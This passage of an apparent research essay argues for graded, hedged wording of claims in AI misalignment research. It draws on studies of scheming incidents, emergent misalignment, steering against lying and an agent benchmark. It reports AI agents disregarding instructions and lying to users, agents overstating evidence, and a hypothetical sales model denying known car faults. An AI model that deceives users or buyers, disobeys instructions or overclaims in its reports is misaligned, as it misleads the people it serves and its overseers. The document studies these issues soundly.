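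Some of the criticism has a good answer. If a developer claims that a model always follows its rules, one well-documented failure refutes the claim without any control group. Researchers need controls when they say how likely the behaviour is or what causes it. Mental terms are also hard to avoid in this field, because deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself. Summerfield and colleagues would accept the word "deception" if an experiment established that the model gave false information while holding an accurate representation of the facts.

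In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) accept several of these limitations and look for evidence outside the laboratory. They analysed more than 183,000 transcripts of AI interactions that users posted on X, and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In some incidents, agents disregarded direct instructions or lied to users. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold.

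This is good evidence that such behaviour isn't confined to contrived tests. But it can't show how common the behaviour is, because nobody knows how many conversations went unposted. Growing use of agents could also explain part of the rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the incidents "scheming-related", a category that includes open disobedience, so describing them as 698 cases of scheming would be an overclaim.

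*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) turns similar concerns into rules for wording. It cites GRADE as a precedent and defines three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a stated setting, functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has safety-relevant effects in plausible use, and causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens. Under its rules, authors should declare their level of evidence, and they need causal-mechanistic evidence for any claim about intent or mechanism.

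Two experiments by Gupta and colleagues show how easy it is to conclude too much from a result. Both concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data makes it misbehave more broadly. When they instead trained a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, the judging model still rated 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A team that found a rate of 8% after harmful training, but ran no such control, couldn't attribute all of it to the harmful content. Gupta and colleagues also rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

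These levels, like the causal ladder, classify claims by type, not by certainty. Behavioural evidence can come from ten conversations or ten thousand. An author therefore needs to know the type of evidence to choose the verb, and the grade to decide how much to hedge.

### Standard sentences for each grade

Medicine already has standard wording for each level of certainty. In an example from Schünemann and colleagues about children taking antibiotics, probiotics "probably" decrease diarrhoea in children under five, where the evidence was of moderate certainty, and "may" decrease it in older children, where certainty was low. High-certainty evidence gets a plain verb, such as "reduces", and when certainty is very low, reviewers write that the effect is very uncertain. Null results are worded the same way, so low-certainty evidence on side effects led to the conclusion that there "may be little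 or no difference". Cochrane requires reviewers to draw conclusions about certainty in the text of the review, so a rating in a table isn't enough.

Suppose a team runs a steering experiment and writes, "The model represents deception in layer 20." That is too strong at any grade, because steering shows only what happens when researchers intervene. Changing it to "probably represents" adds a hedge but keeps the wrong verb. The team should first replace the verb with one that describes the intervention, then add the hedge. In the table, *v* is the steering direction and the threshold is 10 percentage points.

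| Grade | If the effect exceeds the threshold | If the effect is negligible |
|---|---|---|
| High | In this model, subtracting *v* at layer 20 reduces the rate of lying by at least 10 points | In this model, subtracting *v* at layer 20 makes little or no difference to the rate of lying |
| Moderate | … probably reduces the rate of lying by at least 10 points | … probably makes little or no difference |
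| Low | … may reduce the rate of lying by at least 10 points | … may make little or no difference |
| Very low | It is very uncertain whether subtracting *v* reduces the rate of lying by at least 10 points | It is very uncertain whether subtracting *v* makes an important difference |

A conclusion about a probe would use the verb "predicts" instead of "reduces". If nobody has run a required control, that should be stated in the conclusion, because the evidence then has a range of possible grades.

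The hedges "probably" and "may" could mislead readers. "Probably" normally means more likely than not, but nobody has yet counted how often moderate-grade findings about model internals hold up. "May" is so common in research papers that readers could miss that it stands for a grade. The author should therefore add the grade and the main reason for it, for example "(moderate certainty, because the effect in a second model may be below 10 points)".

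The tense of a conclusion also affects how much it claims. "Subtracting *v* reduced the rate of lying from 30% to 16% in our test" is accurate at any grade, because it only reports what happened. "Reduces" also covers conversations outside the test, so the evidence for it needs a grade. An author who is unsure of the grade can use the past tense.

### Whether a grade changes the wording

Writers can know the grade and still ignore it. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four open-weight AI agents on 65 medical questions drawn from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The agents searched the medical literature and answered each question three times. A judging model then compared each answer with the review and checked whether the answer's wording matched the review's grade, using the phrases above.

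The agents missed the direction of the effect in 3% to 7% of attempts, and were more than one level away from the right certainty in 2% to 4%. The most common fault was wording that didn't match the grade, which occurred in 19% to 33% of attempts. In 92% of these failures, the agents stated an acceptable level of certainty but didn't word the effect to match it.

Some of the mismatched wording could still fit the agent's own grade. The benchmark accepts a stated level that is one step off, so an agent that called moderate evidence high and then dropped the hedge would lose the point for wording. This can't explain plain statements about low-certainty evidence, because they don't fit any of the accepted levels. Yet the agents failed most often on low-certainty evidence, in 48% of attempts, compared with 29% for moderate, 10% for high and 5% for very low.

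Of the 639 answers by agents that had read the review, 114 (18%) still worded the effect too strongly. Agents that never retrieved the review failed on wording in 54% of answers, compared with 21% for agents that did, so a published grade may help. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the grade, because agents without the review also lacked its results, and Gumus didn't control which agents found it.

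In a second test, Gumus hid the reviews from the agents. Across both tests, 202 answers were too strong, and in 92 of them the agent stated without hedging that a treatment makes little or no difference. Gumus has left physicians to decide whether such statements should be penalized. In AI safety they should be, because a developer has a strong interest in announcing null results such as a finding that its model doesn't deceive users.

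A second judging model found almost the same rate of wording failures (27.7% against 26.3%), but physicians haven't yet checked either judge. All four agents ran on a laptop, so the results don't show how well the strongest commercial models would do. Still, the results are a good reason to have the program that computes a grade also write the sentence.

None of this tests whether grading makes AI safety researchers more careful. Joshi and colleagues measured wording without trying to change it, and Gupta and colleagues studied the reliability of misalignment results. A conference could test this directly by randomly dividing its submissions on model internals into two groups. Authors in one group would grade their main claim and put the matching sentence in the abstract. The others would receive a reminder of similar length to word their claims carefully, so that extra attention alone couldn't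 explain a difference. If half of the main claims in the reminder group were too strong, roughly as in the audit, the conference would need about 170 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35% in the grading group.

The raters should work in two teams. One would read the methods and results with the conclusions removed, and choose the strongest sentence the evidence supports. The other would code the sentence the authors wrote. A rater who did both jobs could guess an author's group from a word such as "probably", and the guess might influence their judgment of the evidence. The second team would need a codebook that counts hedges. Models could do some of the rating cheaply, since the 1,468 ratings in the audit cost about $139. But people would have to check the models' ratings, because the models in the audit disagreed so much.

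The conference should also count claims that are too weak. If every author wrote "may", overclaiming would nearly disappear, but readers could no longer tell strong findings from weak ones. A further trial could show safety staff the same finding with either the original or the graded sentence, and ask whether they would rely on a monitor based on that finding. Better wording is useful only if it makes such decisions match the evidence more closely.

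Researchers could run a pilot with AI agents first. They would give an agent the same results several hundred times, include the grade in a random half of the runs, and compare the abstracts it writes. The pilot would show little about human authors, but the result would still be useful because agents already write papers.

### When to act on a low grade

Cautious wording can lead to the opposite mistake. A busy reader may take "low certainty that the model hides faults from buyers" to mean that the model probably doesn't hide them. The claim that it hides faults and the claim that it doesn't each need their own grade. An inconclusive result is weak evidence for both, so the team should publish the two grades together. It should also avoid the phrase "no evidence of deception", because that would also be true if nobody had tested for deception.

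Early warnings often rest on weak evidence, because someone has to notice a behaviour before anyone can design controls for it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that demands for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. But Summerfield and colleagues oppose accepting weaker evidence for claims about catastrophic risks, because judging evidence by how much is at stake can lead to groupthink and confirmation bias.

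Gupta and colleagues also want claims to reflect the evidence whatever the stakes, but argue that weak evidence can still justify action. In their scheme, behavioural evidence can be enough for monitoring, further investigation and disclosure, while functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting deployment. The stakes can therefore influence how people respond to a finding without changing its grade.

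GRADE separates certainty from action in the same way. In the covid-19 antibody case, the guideline panel had only very indirect evidence about the new variants but strongly recommended against the drugs. This can be reasonable because a drug that may have stopped working still has costs and possible side effects.

The same reasoning applies to a safety decision. Suppose a company provides the salesman model to car dealers. In one experiment, the model denied known faults more often when told in its instructions that dealers rank it by sales. The team grades the evidence low because the interval includes the threshold and nobody has tested a second model. The company expects the effect, if real, to cost buyers and dealers $2 million.

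Staff could check all conversations about faults for a month. This would cost $50,000 and prevent about half of the loss, or $1 million. The checks are worthwhile if the probability that the effect is real exceeds 5% ($50,000/$1,000,000). Withdrawing the model would cost $800,000 and prevent the whole loss. That is $750,000 more than the checks, to prevent another $1 million of losses, so withdrawal is the better choice only if the probability exceeds 75%.

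The team can't convert a low grade into a probability, but here it only needs to judge whether the probability is below 5%, above 75% or in between. The team would struggle to defend a figure below 5% after an experiment with sound controls found the effect, or one above 75% when nobody has repeated the experiment. That leaves the middle range, so the company should start the checks now and repeat the experiment during the month.

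The team's notice to dealers can make a cautious claim and still announce a firm action: "The model may deny known faults more often when its instructions mention sales rankings. From today, our staff will check these conversations." The team does not need to exaggerate the evidence, because a low grade is enough to justify the checks. It should also decide beforehand what result would end the checks, or one weak finding could keep staff checking conversations for years.
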